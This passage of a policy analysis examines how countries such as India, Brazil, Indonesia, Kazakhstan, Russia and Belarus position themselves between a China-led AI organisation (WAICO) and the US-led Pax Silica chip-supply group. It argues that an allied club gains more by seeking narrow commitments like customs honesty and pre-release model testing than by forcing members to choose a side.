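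Only Pax Silica, a group formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals, is American-led. The Global Partnership on AI and the Council of Europe's convention include the United States but are not led by it, so the first three rows are weaker evidence than they appear. None of WAICO's best-known members belongs to the allied testing network. The overlap is mostly in trade and general principles, with hardly any where governments share chip technology or sensitive tests.

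India is probably the most telling case. It stayed out of WAICO and joined Pax Silica, yet it belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, whose leaders have agreed to coordinate AI rules and technical standards while respecting national sovereignty (Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*). India seems to want American supplies and influence over whatever standards China and Russia write.

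Judging by the ministers they sent to Shanghai, governments probably wanted technology and investment from WAICO more than an alliance against the United States. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that Brazil sent Esther Dweck, who runs its public services. South Africa's science minister signed, according to BRICS Africa Channel, and so did Indonesia's coordinating minister for the economy and Kazakhstan's minister for AI. In July 2025 the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa as well as China, had called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and for developing countries to have better access to the technology.

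Russia and Belarus, by contrast, have little to lose by choosing China, since both are under Western sanctions. Russia's foreign ministry presents AI as another area of cooperation with Beijing, according to Kazakov, and the Belarusian state newspaper welcomes WAICO as a step towards "fair" control of AI (SB News' *Development under control*).

Most of the others would lose something whichever side they chose, so an allied club has a good reason not to make them choose. If Washington refused chips to every WAICO member, Kazakhstan would have to give up either its Nvidia order or its seat in Shanghai, and Indonesia would have less reason to look for chips smuggled for China or anyone else. The club could instead ask WAICO's members for narrower commitments, such as honest customs records and tests for powerful models before public release. China calls for risk assessment and traceable AI services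 in its own texts, so it would find those requests awkward to oppose.
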